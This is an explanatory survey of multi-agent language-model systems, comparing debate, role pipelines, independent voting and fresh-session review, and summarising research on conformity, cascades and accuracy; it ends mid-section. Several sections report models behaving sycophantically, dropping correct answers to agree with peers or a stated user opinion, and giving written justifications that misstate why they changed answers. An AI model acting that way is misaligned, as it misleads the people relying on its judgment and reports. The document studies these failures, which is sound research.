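# Information sharing versus isolation among agents in multi-agent language-model systems

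## What do agents share, and what does isolation withhold?

A multi-agent language-model system uses several language models, or several copies of one model, to work on the same task. Developers use such systems to review code, answer exam-style questions, write software and check documents. They must decide how much of one another's work the agents can read. In some designs, every agent reads the others' conclusions and can revise its own. In others, each agent works alone and a program combines the results afterwards. Reading another agent's answer can help an agent notice its own mistake, but it can also lead it to copy the other agent's mistake.

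### The parts of a system

In this field, an agent is a language model with a task, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Two agents often run on the same underlying model and differ only in their instructions, and in many experiments they are identical. Apart from what the model learned in training, an agent's only information is its context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. A session is one continuous exchange with a model. Its context contains only what someone has put there, and a new session starts empty unless software copies something in from an earlier one.

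Agents share information when a controlling program, which is ordinary software rather than a model, copies one agent's output into another's context. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that lists the other agents' solutions and then continues, "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". When agents are isolated, the program does not copy output between them.

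The aggregator is the rule or agent that turns several outputs into one. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that most systems use a majority vote, an agent acting as judge, or consensus, meaning that no agent disagrees with the proposed answer. The review also describes a system as a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that B can see A's output. Full debate has arrows in both directions between every pair of agents. A pipeline is a line of arrows, and in an independent vote every arrow ends at the aggregator.

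### One code review, four designs

Suppose a model has written a function that splits a company's customer list into pages of fifty for printing. Early in that session, the user supplied a sample file of exactly 100 customers, and the model chose to calculate the number of pages by dividing the number of customers by fifty and rounding down. The sample prints correctly, but a list of 120 customers produces only two pages, which leave out the last twenty customers. The task is to find out whether the function is correct.

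In a debate, three agents first read the function and the question and nothing else. Say that one reports the missing customers and two approve the code. Before the next round the controlling program gives each agent the question again, its own first answer, and the full answers of the other two, reasoning included. The agent that found the bug now reads two approvals, while each approving agent reads one approval and one account of twenty lost customers. All three revise, and after the last round the aggregator takes the majority. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, write the standard procedure as three functions, which in words are:

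- first answer = S(question)
- next answer = U(question, own last answer, peers' last answers)
- group result = A(all answers of the final round)

S produces an opening answer, U produces a revision, and A is the aggregator. Designs differ largely in the inputs to U. Bao and colleagues' own variant adds notes between agents as an input. Before revising, each agent writes a note to every other agent about that agent's answer, so four agents exchange twelve notes in a round and each reads the three addressed to it.

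*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a different form of debate, with two debaters and a judge. The debaters speak in a fixed order, each reading the whole debate so far, and the prompt for the negative side instructs it to disagree. After each round, the judge, an agent that acts as the aggregator, reads the same history and decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If it finds none by the last round, it extracts an answer from the history.

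A role-based pipeline gives agents different jobs and passes work from one to the next. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) built a short pipeline for code review. A Worker lists problems in the code. A Verifier reads those findings along with the Worker's reasoning and confirms or rejects each one. A Director then accepts or rejects the confirmed findings. If the Worker misses a problem, the Verifier cannot add it, because it can only confirm or reject what the Worker listed.

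Larger pipelines cover all of software development. In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), a Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, an Architect turns that into file lists and interface definitions, a Project Manager distributes the work, Engineers write the code, and a quality-assurance Engineer writes test cases. The Engineer also runs the code and its tests, and may retry up to three times. A requirement that every customer appear on some page could reach the tests this way if the Product Manager wrote it down. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead divides design, coding and testing into small subtasks and assigns two agents to each. One agent gives instructions, the other carries them out, and they talk until they agree on a solution.

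Independent voting is simpler. For example, five agents read the function and the question in separate sessions, unaware of one another, and a program counts their verdicts. Counting is easy when the agents judge only whether the function is correct, but harder when they describe what is wrong with it, because code reviewers phrase the same complaint in different ways. The voting method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) works only for answers from a fixed set. A voting system for open-ended review also needs a rule, or another agent, to decide when two reports describe the same bug.

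The last design isolates the reviewer from the session that produced the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes it in four phases. First, the user and a model produce the function in one session. The user then exports the finished function and discards the conversation. Next, a new session reads the function and a standard prompt, which asks for checks of factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and missing pieces. Finally, the findings are used to improve the function. The new session never reads about the sample file of 100 customers, so nothing in its context suggests that whole pages are enough. It also never reads that the company wants every customer printed, unless a comment in the code records it. Song puts the reviewer's context at about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models count text), compared with 50,000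 or more for a production session. Song has also tested the method against review inside the original session.

### Where the designs came from

Human institutions used similar arrangements long before. In the 1950s researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for forecasting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, a coordinator sends back a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers. Delphi thus shares conclusions but hides who holds them, so that an expert's reputation doesn't decide the result. Double-blind journal review also hides identities. Authors and reviewers don't see each other's names, but the reviewers read the finished paper in full. Song names peer review, editing, and code review by someone other than the programmer as the models for fresh-session review.

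Voting came first among language-model methods. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency as an alternative to taking the one answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. They sampled many chains of reasoning from one model, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent answer. They hypothesized that correct chains, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

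Debate between agents followed in May 2023. Du and colleagues reported gains over a majority vote, though later experiments found cases where debate lowers accuracy. Liang and colleagues wanted to address a problem with self-reflection, in which a model is asked to criticise and improve its own answer. They argued that once an agent is confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong, and called this "Degeneration of Thought". On 200 arithmetic questions with an intuitive but wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% without either method, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. The prompts also told one debater to disagree, so the gain from debate can't be attributed to reading another agent's answers alone.

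The software pipelines appeared in July and August of the same year. Hong and colleagues modelled MetaGPT on companies' standard operating procedures. They compared free conversation among agents to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as players pass it on, and had their agents exchange structured documents and diagrams instead. MetaGPT solved 85.9% and 87.7% of the problems in two sets of short programming tasks on a single attempt. In ChatDev's evaluation, which used its own set of software descriptions, ChatDev scored well above MetaGPT. Both evaluations compared whole systems, so they don't measure how much any role gained from what it read.

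### What can cross from one agent to another

Agents can share seven kinds of material: raw data, the finished work, the original instructions, reasoning, conclusions, confidence, and the author's identity. In the paging example, the raw data would be the customer file and the output of test runs. The table shows what an agent reads before its final judgment in the basic form of each design.

| Item | Debate | Role-based pipeline | Independent vote | Fresh-session review |
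|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | If the question includes it | If the role needs it | If the question includes it | No |
| The finished function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original instructions | If the question includes them | Often, as a requirements document | If the question includes them | No |
| Others' reasoning | Yes | Varies | No | No |
| Others' conclusions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Others' confidence | As worded in their answers | If a role reports it | No | No |
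| Author's identity | "Other agents" | By role | No | No |

The many conditional entries show that a designer decides about each item separately, and even systems known for openness withhold a good deal. MetaGPT keeps a common message pool that any agent can read, but each role subscribes only to the documents relevant to its job. The Architect, for example, follows the Product Manager's requirements and can ignore the tester's reports. ChatDev carries the full dialogue forward within a phase but passes only the agreed solution to the next, so a tester would receive the paging function without the discussion that led to it. Qian and colleagues adopted this rule because the models' contexts were too short to hold everything, and they add that it keeps agents from being overwhelmed by detail.

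Experimenters also choose what each agent sees. Song ran two kinds of reviewer in fresh sessions. One read only the finished work, and the other also read the prompt that had requested it. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song gave three analysts the raw records of an experiment but not one another's interpretations. Another agent, which had done no analysis itself, combined the three reports.

Agents can also share conclusions without reasoning, or reasoning without conclusions, although debate normally delivers both in one message. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) varied what a debating agent received from its peers: their full responses, their final answers alone, their reasoning with the final-answer line removed, or nothing. Removing that line does not always hide the conclusion, since the reasoning can reveal it. They also kept the text the same and changed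 its stated author. Attributing a peer's words to the reading agent itself substantially changed their influence, and in all three models tested, a stated track record moved answers more than a professional title did. The author's identity is therefore a separate item to share or withhold, because it affects answers even when the text is the same.

An agent can share its confidence in words ("I am certain that this is correct") or as a number. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed such a number from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output. Sharing confidence gives the receiving agent a reason to weigh one peer above another, but can mislead it if the confidence is misplaced.

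Withholding a message from an agent does not guarantee that the agent won't get its content, because agents with tools can read files that contain traces of other people's work. When Song had a model solve the same programming problem in several isolated sessions, each session started from a clean copy of the code from just before the fix. Separate chat windows with a shared folder would have isolated the sessions very little. Song also deleted the later version history, because in an earlier case that history had let models look up the accepted solution.

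### Isolation from peers and isolation from one's own earlier work

An agent can lack its peers' answers, the record of its own earlier work, or both. Designers decide separately whether to withhold each, and the word "isolated" doesn't specify which they withheld. An agent that reconsiders alone, as in self-reflection, reads its own previous answer but not its peers'. Song's Verifier has no earlier view of the code, but it reads the Worker's view. From the second round on, a debating agent reads both its own answer and its peers', while a voter reads neither. A fresh-session reviewer reads the finished work, but not a peer's verdict or the history of how the work was produced. The same model may well have written that work, but nobody tells the reviewer so.

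The difference matters because Liang and colleagues and Song propose opposite remedies for a similar problem. Both hold that a model asked to reconsider its own answer tends to defend it. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of outside feedback, so they add other agents' arguments to the context. Song attributes it to the history of producing the answer, including the intermediate reasoning and early decisions, and proposes removing that history. For the paging function, debate would show the author a critic's objection about 120 customers, while a fresh session would remove the sample file that made the mistake look reasonable. An experiment that supports adding critics is therefore little evidence for or against removing history, and a system could do both.

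Neither kind of isolation makes agents statistically independent. Five copies of one model may overlook the last page for the same reason, even if they never communicate. Hao and colleagues specify that "independently" in their procedure means only without communication.

### Four biases, and why a changed answer does not identify them

Conformity is a change of answer toward peers' answers, for any reason. In the code review, an agent would show conformity if it repeated its bug report when questioned again alone but dropped the report after reading two approvals. The term is deliberately neutral, so it also covers an agent that corrects a wrong answer because a peer has shown it the error.

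Sycophancy is agreement with a stated view beyond what the evidence warrants. A tester can check for it by submitting the same function twice, once with the remark "I'm fairly sure this works" and once with "I'm fairly sure this is broken", and seeing whether the model's verdict changes to match the remark. Training is one likely source. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings of their replies, and Song, summarising earlier research, attributes the tendency to agree partly to what the raters preferred.

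Anchoring is the pull of an early piece of information on later judgments. It produces an order effect. When two reviewers read the same pair of notes about the function in opposite orders, each verdict leans toward the note that came first. Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion already held or supplied. It is easiest to see in an agent that can run code. After reading that the function is correct, such an agent tests it on 50, 100 and 150 customers, sees every page print, and stops testing.

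The agent that reported the bug in round one and approved the code in round two has conformed, by definition, but it was not necessarily sycophantic. It may have deferred to the two confident agents, found their argument persuasive on the merits, or given extra weight to evidence for the verdict they had already reached. It may also have changed its answer for reasons unrelated to the other agents, which is common.

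Hao and colleagues measured how often agents change their answers with and without seeing their peers' answers. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The analysis covers 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gives 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again under separate conditions that all started from its first answer. Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of pairs when they reconsidered without seeing any peer's response, and in 46.9% when they read the peers' answers without the reasoning. In 55.1% of the pairs that changed after the agent read its peers' answers, the agent had also changed its answer when reconsidering alone, though not always to the same alternative. Crediting the peers with every change seen in a debate would therefore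 overstate their influence.

This study defines strict conformity as an agent keeping its answer when reconsidering alone but adopting a peer's answer after seeing it. Of the 3,277 pairs in which the answer stayed stable without peers, 960 (29.3%) met this definition. In these cases, the agent replaced a wrong answer with the right one 349 times, a right answer with a wrong one 295 times, and one wrong answer with another 316 times.

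The percentages vary with the model and the prompt. On the same test, reconsidering alone changed 11.9% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when given a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. A debate prompt that asks agents to "update" their responses will therefore cause some changes by itself.

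Batra and colleagues point out that accuracy scores do not distinguish an agent that adopts a correct peer's answer after checking it from one that defers to a confident peer who happens to be right. Of the 2,400 questions in their benchmark, 700 have no reference answer, so a changed answer on these shows influence without any question of correctness. They also compare every debate with a run in which the same agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' responses.

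*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with self-correction under the same revision prompt, and adds a condition that replaces the peers' responses with coherent reasoning about unrelated problems. If answers change as much after the unrelated reasoning as after a peer's review, the change comes from the extra text rather than the peer's argument. Separating persuasion from deference requires another comparison, which Batra and colleagues made by keeping the words of a message and changing the name on it.

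## Why do agents give up correct answers after reading their peers?

Three things could explain why the agent that found the paging bug went on to approve the function. Its peers may have offered an argument or fact that would persuade a careful reader, even though their conclusion was wrong. The agent may have deferred to them because they agreed with each other or sounded confident. Or the added text may have disrupted its reasoning, perhaps because two long messages about page numbers distracted it from its own calculation for 120 customers. More than one of these can happen in the same debate.

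Experimenters can rarely tell from the transcript alone why an agent gave up a correct answer, because the agent usually writes a justification whatever the real reason. Instead, they change one part of what the agent reads and hold the rest fixed. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the peers' influence.

| Change to what the agent reads | If evidence is the cause | If deference is the cause | If disturbance is the cause |
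|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peers' answers, remove their reasoning | Influence falls sharply | Influence largely remains | Influence falls with the amount of text |
| Keep the words, change their stated author | Influence stays the same | Influence changes | Influence stays the same |
| Replace the messages with unrelated text of equal length | Influence disappears | Influence disappears | Influence remains |

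Real results are harder to interpret because a peer's bare answer is some evidence if the peer is usually right, and a good track record justifies giving its words more weight. Deference is therefore easiest to recognise when an agent changes its answer because of a label that has no bearing on accuracy.

### Harmful and helpful flips

Many studies begin by counting harmful flips, from a correct answer to a wrong one, and helpful flips, from a wrong answer to a correct one. Raw counts can mislead because they depend on how many answers were correct at the start. If 80 of 100 answers start out correct, and agents abandon 10% of the correct answers and fix 30% of the wrong ones, they lose eight correct answers and gain six. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though agents were three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to abandon a correct one.

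Let p be the share of answers that start out correct, h the share of those that become wrong after discussion, and g the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Accuracy then changes by (1 − p)g − ph. At 80% initial accuracy, g must be more than four times h for discussion to help.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among agents using three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Groups of three agents debated each question for two rounds, then settled the answer by majority vote. The questions came from CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge; MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; and GSM8K, which contains school math problems. The researchers used 100 questions in each run and repeated it with five random seeds. The table compares majority votes taken before and after debate for six of the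 ten combinations of agents.

| Agents | CommonSenseQA, before → after (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) | GSM8K, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
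| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Debate lowered accuracy in all ten combinations on CommonSenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. The standard errors range from about one to four points, so changes of a point or two mean little by themselves, but the larger losses are harder to dismiss. Two Llama agents lost about eight points on MMLU when they debated with the weaker Mistral and gained three with the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Having a majority of stronger agents therefore did not prevent a weaker one from lowering the group's accuracy.

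Most agents that started with a wrong answer did not correct it, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. This may be deference to the majority, but it may also reflect the difficulty of the question. An agent is often alone with a correct answer because the question is hard, and its answers to hard questions may be unstable. Wynn and colleagues also did not test agents that reconsidered without peers, and Hao and colleagues' results show that many answers change in that condition too.

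To test for sycophancy, Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and instructed them to maximise it. They based the prompt on studies in which paying people for correct answers reduced partisan bias on factual questions. The prompt did not significantly reduce switches from correct to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them. This is some evidence against the view that agents knowingly give up accuracy to agree with their peers, but one prompt is a weak test. An agent that treats its peers' agreement as a sign of correctness would still follow them under the payoff prompt.

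### Sycophancy in debaters and judges

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's job in the debate. A debater is supposed to keep an accurate position when others disagree, but a sycophantic one drops its correct answer to match a wrong one. A sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident answer despite its errors, instead of properly assessing the debaters' answers.

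They use three measures:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers questions on which the agents start out divided and at least one is right. It is the share of these that do not end in unanimous agreement on the correct answer. With a judge, it is the share on which the judge picks a wrong answer.
- The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.
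- The sycophancy score runs from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reads the dialogue and rates how far an agent echoes the others instead of reasoning for itself.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B debated in groups of two or three for five rounds. When two Llama agents debated CommonsenseQA without a judge, they failed to agree on the correct answer for 86.4% of the questions that divided them. Adding a third Llama agent lowered this to 49.4%, and adding a judge to the original pair lowered it to 41.2%. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, debaters with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.902). Judges' sycophancy scores also correlated with the collapse rate, at 0.639.

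These figures are less direct evidence of sycophancy than they appear. Without a judge, the collapse rate also counts debates in which the agents kept disagreeing, so agents that stick to their answers raise it too. The two measures behind the 0.902 correlation overlap, since a rater who sees an agent switch to a peer's answer has a reason to call that an echo. The prompt also limited each explanation to 100 words, which left agents little room to show independent reasoning.

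A second experiment changed the agents' agreeableness directly. Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. With two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy varied from 81.98% to 83.87% depending on the combination of prompts, and was lowest with two peacemakers. With one Qwen and one Llama agent, it varied from 78.95% to 82.06%, and was highest with two troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, in debates between Llama and Qwen on MMLU-Pro. Changing the judge's persona made little difference.

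Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers because many of their best combinations had both. The evidence is stronger against pairing two peacemakers than for any particular mix. They searched up to 81 combinations on one set of questions, so the top result is probably partly luck.

### Which part of a peer's message changes the answer?

Batra and colleagues came closer to separating evidence from deference by altering the peer's message piece by piece. They tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and compared the probabilities that an agent gave to a disagreeing peer's answer and to its own earlier one. On Qwen, the peer's answer alone multiplied the odds of the peer's option by about 1.8, while the peer's reasoning without its final-answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the two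 effects combined on Qwen and 60% on Gemma.

The content of a message therefore matters a good deal, as the evidence explanation predicts. The content was not necessarily sound, since a wrong peer can also write a persuasive argument. The bare answer also had an effect, even with no argument to evaluate.

Batra and colleagues found that relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own raised the odds that the agent would choose that answer by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the same text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A peer described as a professor with a poor track record had less influence than a peer with no description. Following a reliable source is sensible when its track record is real, but an agent that reads only a description of the source cannot check that record.

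The same study also examined when an agent settles on its new answer, by forcing it to answer just after it had read its peers and before it wrote any reasoning. Among the answers that changed in debate, this early answer already matched the final one in 65.4% of cases on Qwen, 52.4% on Llama and 48.5% on Gemma. When agents reconsidered without peers, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. An early decision does not prove blind deference, because an agent can take in an argument while reading it. But it does mean that the agent's written explanation is often a poor guide to why it changed its answer, which is another weakness of a sycophancy score based on the transcript.

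In tests on Qwen, Batra and colleagues also placed other text between the peers' messages and the forced answer. Repeating a neutral sentence changed little, but reasoning about a different question cut the difference between debate and solitary reconsideration from 43.0 to 4.6 percentage points. Irrelevant reasoning can therefore disturb an agent's choice when extra length alone does not. *The Cost of Consensus* tests this possibility more directly.

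A stated opinion can also affect a model before the model has retrieved an answer. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly until a user named a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text through a stack of layers, information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt around layer 12, and the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onward. Disabling a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy when the user gave no opinion.

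When the user instead asked only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. Chen and colleagues studied users rather than peer agents, but debate researchers still have good reason to test the effect of asking an agent to reconsider separately from the effect of showing it a specific answer.

An agent may also change what it says without fully giving up its earlier view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested hypotheses fixed in advance by decoding models' internal states at the point where an agent begins its second answer. It reports that agents that yield to the majority still represent the premise they started from. If so, unanimous answers at the end of a debate overstate how far the agents agree.

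### The same wrong answer from different groups

A label that carries no information about accuracy gives a cleaner test of deference. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed a model seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, ranging from comparing lines described in text to logical deduction. They measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model switched from the answer it gave alone to the peers' wrong one.

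Without group labels, average conformity was 13.3%. It rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. These averages cover three kinds of group: AI systems and humans, different model families, and two arbitrary groups called Blue and Green. The colours had no connection to accuracy, so better evidence cannot explain why conformity was only 4.2% when peers had the other colour. A model that discounts outsiders would also discount outsiders who are right, so the lower figure does not indicate better judgment.

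In classic experiments on people, a single ally who gives the correct answer sharply reduces conformity. Soffer and colleagues found no such effect in language models when the ally came from the same group as the majority. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct ally to the other, and fell to 5.2% when the groups were reversed. A correct ally can therefore make a model more likely to follow a wrong majority if the majority is labeled as the model's own group and the ally is not. This is one argument for removing identity labels from agents' messages.

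Asking models to reason step by step before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% in the condition without group labels, and most of the group effects disappeared. Experiments in which models answer immediately may therefore overstate how much group labels matter in debates where agents reason first.

### A cascade of sensible decisions

Deferring to others can also be the right decision for an individual agent and still lead the group to a wrong answer. Suppose several reviewers examine the paging function one after another. Each starts out thinking the function is equally likely to be correct or faulty, then forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each then announces only a verdict, which every later reviewer can read.

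1. The first reviewer misses the bug and approves the function.
2. The second reviewer also misses it and approves. Had its private opinion pointed the other way, the evidence would have been balanced, and we assume that it would then have followed its own opinion.
3. The third reviewer suspects a bug. From the two approvals, it can infer that both predecessors privately thought the function correct. One of those opinions cancels its own, which leaves one opinion in favour. The odds that the function is correct are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3, or a probability of 70%. It approves.
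4. The fourth reviewer sees three approvals, but the third would have approved whatever its private opinion had been. The fourth therefore faces the same evidence as the third and approves too, as does everyone after it.

The third reviewer gave up a correct opinion, but it reasoned properly from what it could see and was not sycophantic. The cascade arises because reviewers pass on their verdicts without the checks that led to them. Economists set out theories of this kind in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

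If each reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, the first two are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they split, the process in effect starts again, so a long line of reviewers ends in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time (0.09/(0.09 + 0.49)). If eleven such reviewers voted separately, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so two approvals from copies deserve less weight than this calculation gives them.

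Debating agents lose independent evidence in a similar way. Batra and colleagues found that when groups began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. After three rounds, debating agents were also unanimously wrong more often than agents that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

Batra and colleagues measured the loss of independence by calculating how many independent voters three agents were equivalent to. The formula is 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. It gives three when their errors are unrelated and one when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided them, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered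 alone.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) looked for cascades in much larger populations. The researchers adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In one condition, agents saw no information about earlier choices. In a second, they saw how many recommendations each song had received, and in a third, the list was also sorted by that number. The study used 168,480 agents in total, with a separate population for each of 13 models.

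Seeing the counts moved every population's recommendations away from the choices agents made independently. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did in 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only the counts, and in all 13 when the list was sorted. Persuasive reasoning cannot explain this, because the agents had read no arguments from one another, although a count does carry some information about a song's appeal.

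In the original human experiment, popularity moved back toward independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. The language-model populations showed no consistent correction. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level under the sorted list. The comparison is only rough, because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. No song is a correct answer, so Hashemi and colleagues measured departures from independent judgment rather than harmful flips.

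### When no answer is correct

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers can study changes of position without treating them as errors. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents debate 50 questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some groups used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. At each turn, the agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other position, or no instruction about tone.

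The tone of the instructions strongly affected what agents said about one another's arguments. They reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Their own answers changed much less. In two-member debates, agents switched answers in 4.1% to 5.2% of the sampled turns, and across all groups the final choice matched the initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

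Arguments could still weaken an agent's support for its own reasons. Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its earlier position after reading a peer's objection, and again after reading neutral filler of similar length in a separate test. The rating was lower after the objection than after the filler, so the added length alone does not explain the difference. Inkling's rating rarely changed.

These low rates are compatible with the frequent flips in debates about factual questions. Without an instruction about tone, agents already strongly agreed with most of what their peers wrote, so they often had little reason to change. The models were also newer than those in Wynn and colleagues' debates. The finding shows that agreeable language is an unreliable sign that an agent has changed its position.

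### How much does sycophancy explain?

An agent may follow its peers because it is unsure of its own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, with users instead of peer agents. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and one bit if it divides its answers equally between two options. After a model chose from four options, the user suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked whether the model wanted to switch.

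Models gave in to their peers more often when their earlier answers had varied. On economics questions, they gave in 10.1% of the time on average when they had always given the same answer and 37.6% when they had not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. On medical diagnosis, the averages were closer, at 29.0% and 39.6%. Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model gives in after answering consistently, and uncertainty-driven conformity when its answers had varied.

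Their results suggest that sycophancy plays a large role. Excluding questions on which a model was uncertain lowers the average rate of giving way by only two to three percentage points, because the models were consistent on most questions and still sometimes gave way. Uncertainty probably matters more in debates between copies of one model. The copies can give different opening answers only if the model's answer varies between attempts, so their initial disagreements are concentrated on questions where the model is uncertain.

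Making agents less sycophantic may also fail to stop them from converging. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds without a task or topic. The agents kept introducing new words, but their meaning stayed within a narrow range. The researchers then altered Llama-3-8B's internal activity, reducing its bias toward compliance by 58%, and the conversations still converged. A single model that repeatedly read its own output, with no peers present, showed a similar pattern.

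Kong and colleagues suggest that models retrieve patterns from earlier in the conversation and become more likely to repeat them. Their experiment can't show whether the same steering would reduce harmful flips, because they measured the range of meaning in open conversation and tested the steering on one small model. It does weaken the assumption that agents converge mainly because of sycophancy. A remedy aimed only at sycophancy would also not have helped the third reviewer in the cascade, which had a good reason to follow two mistaken verdicts.

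## Do debating agents answer more accurately than isolated ones?

To tell whether debate is worth using, researchers have to compare a debating group's final accuracy with the accuracy the same agents could reach by voting in isolation. A single agent is too weak a baseline, because voting alone usually raises accuracy.

### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose three agents judge a function separately, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If three such agents debate and reach 76% accuracy, they do better than a single agent but worse than a majority vote without discussion.

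Voting amplifies whatever answer the agents already favour, including a wrong one. If each agent were right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time. Voting can still help at that accuracy on multiple-choice questions, because the wrong votes can split. If each agent picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, a vote of three with random tie-breaking is right 44.8% of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough vote almost always finds the right answer if that answer is the single most likely one. In this example, their guarantee applies only above 100 agents, so it does not cover a panel of three or five.

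These figures overstate the accuracy of voting, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Debate has the same weakness, since debating agents start from the same opening answers as voting agents. A fair test compares a vote on the opening answers with a vote after the debate.

### Why discussion could leave accuracy unchanged

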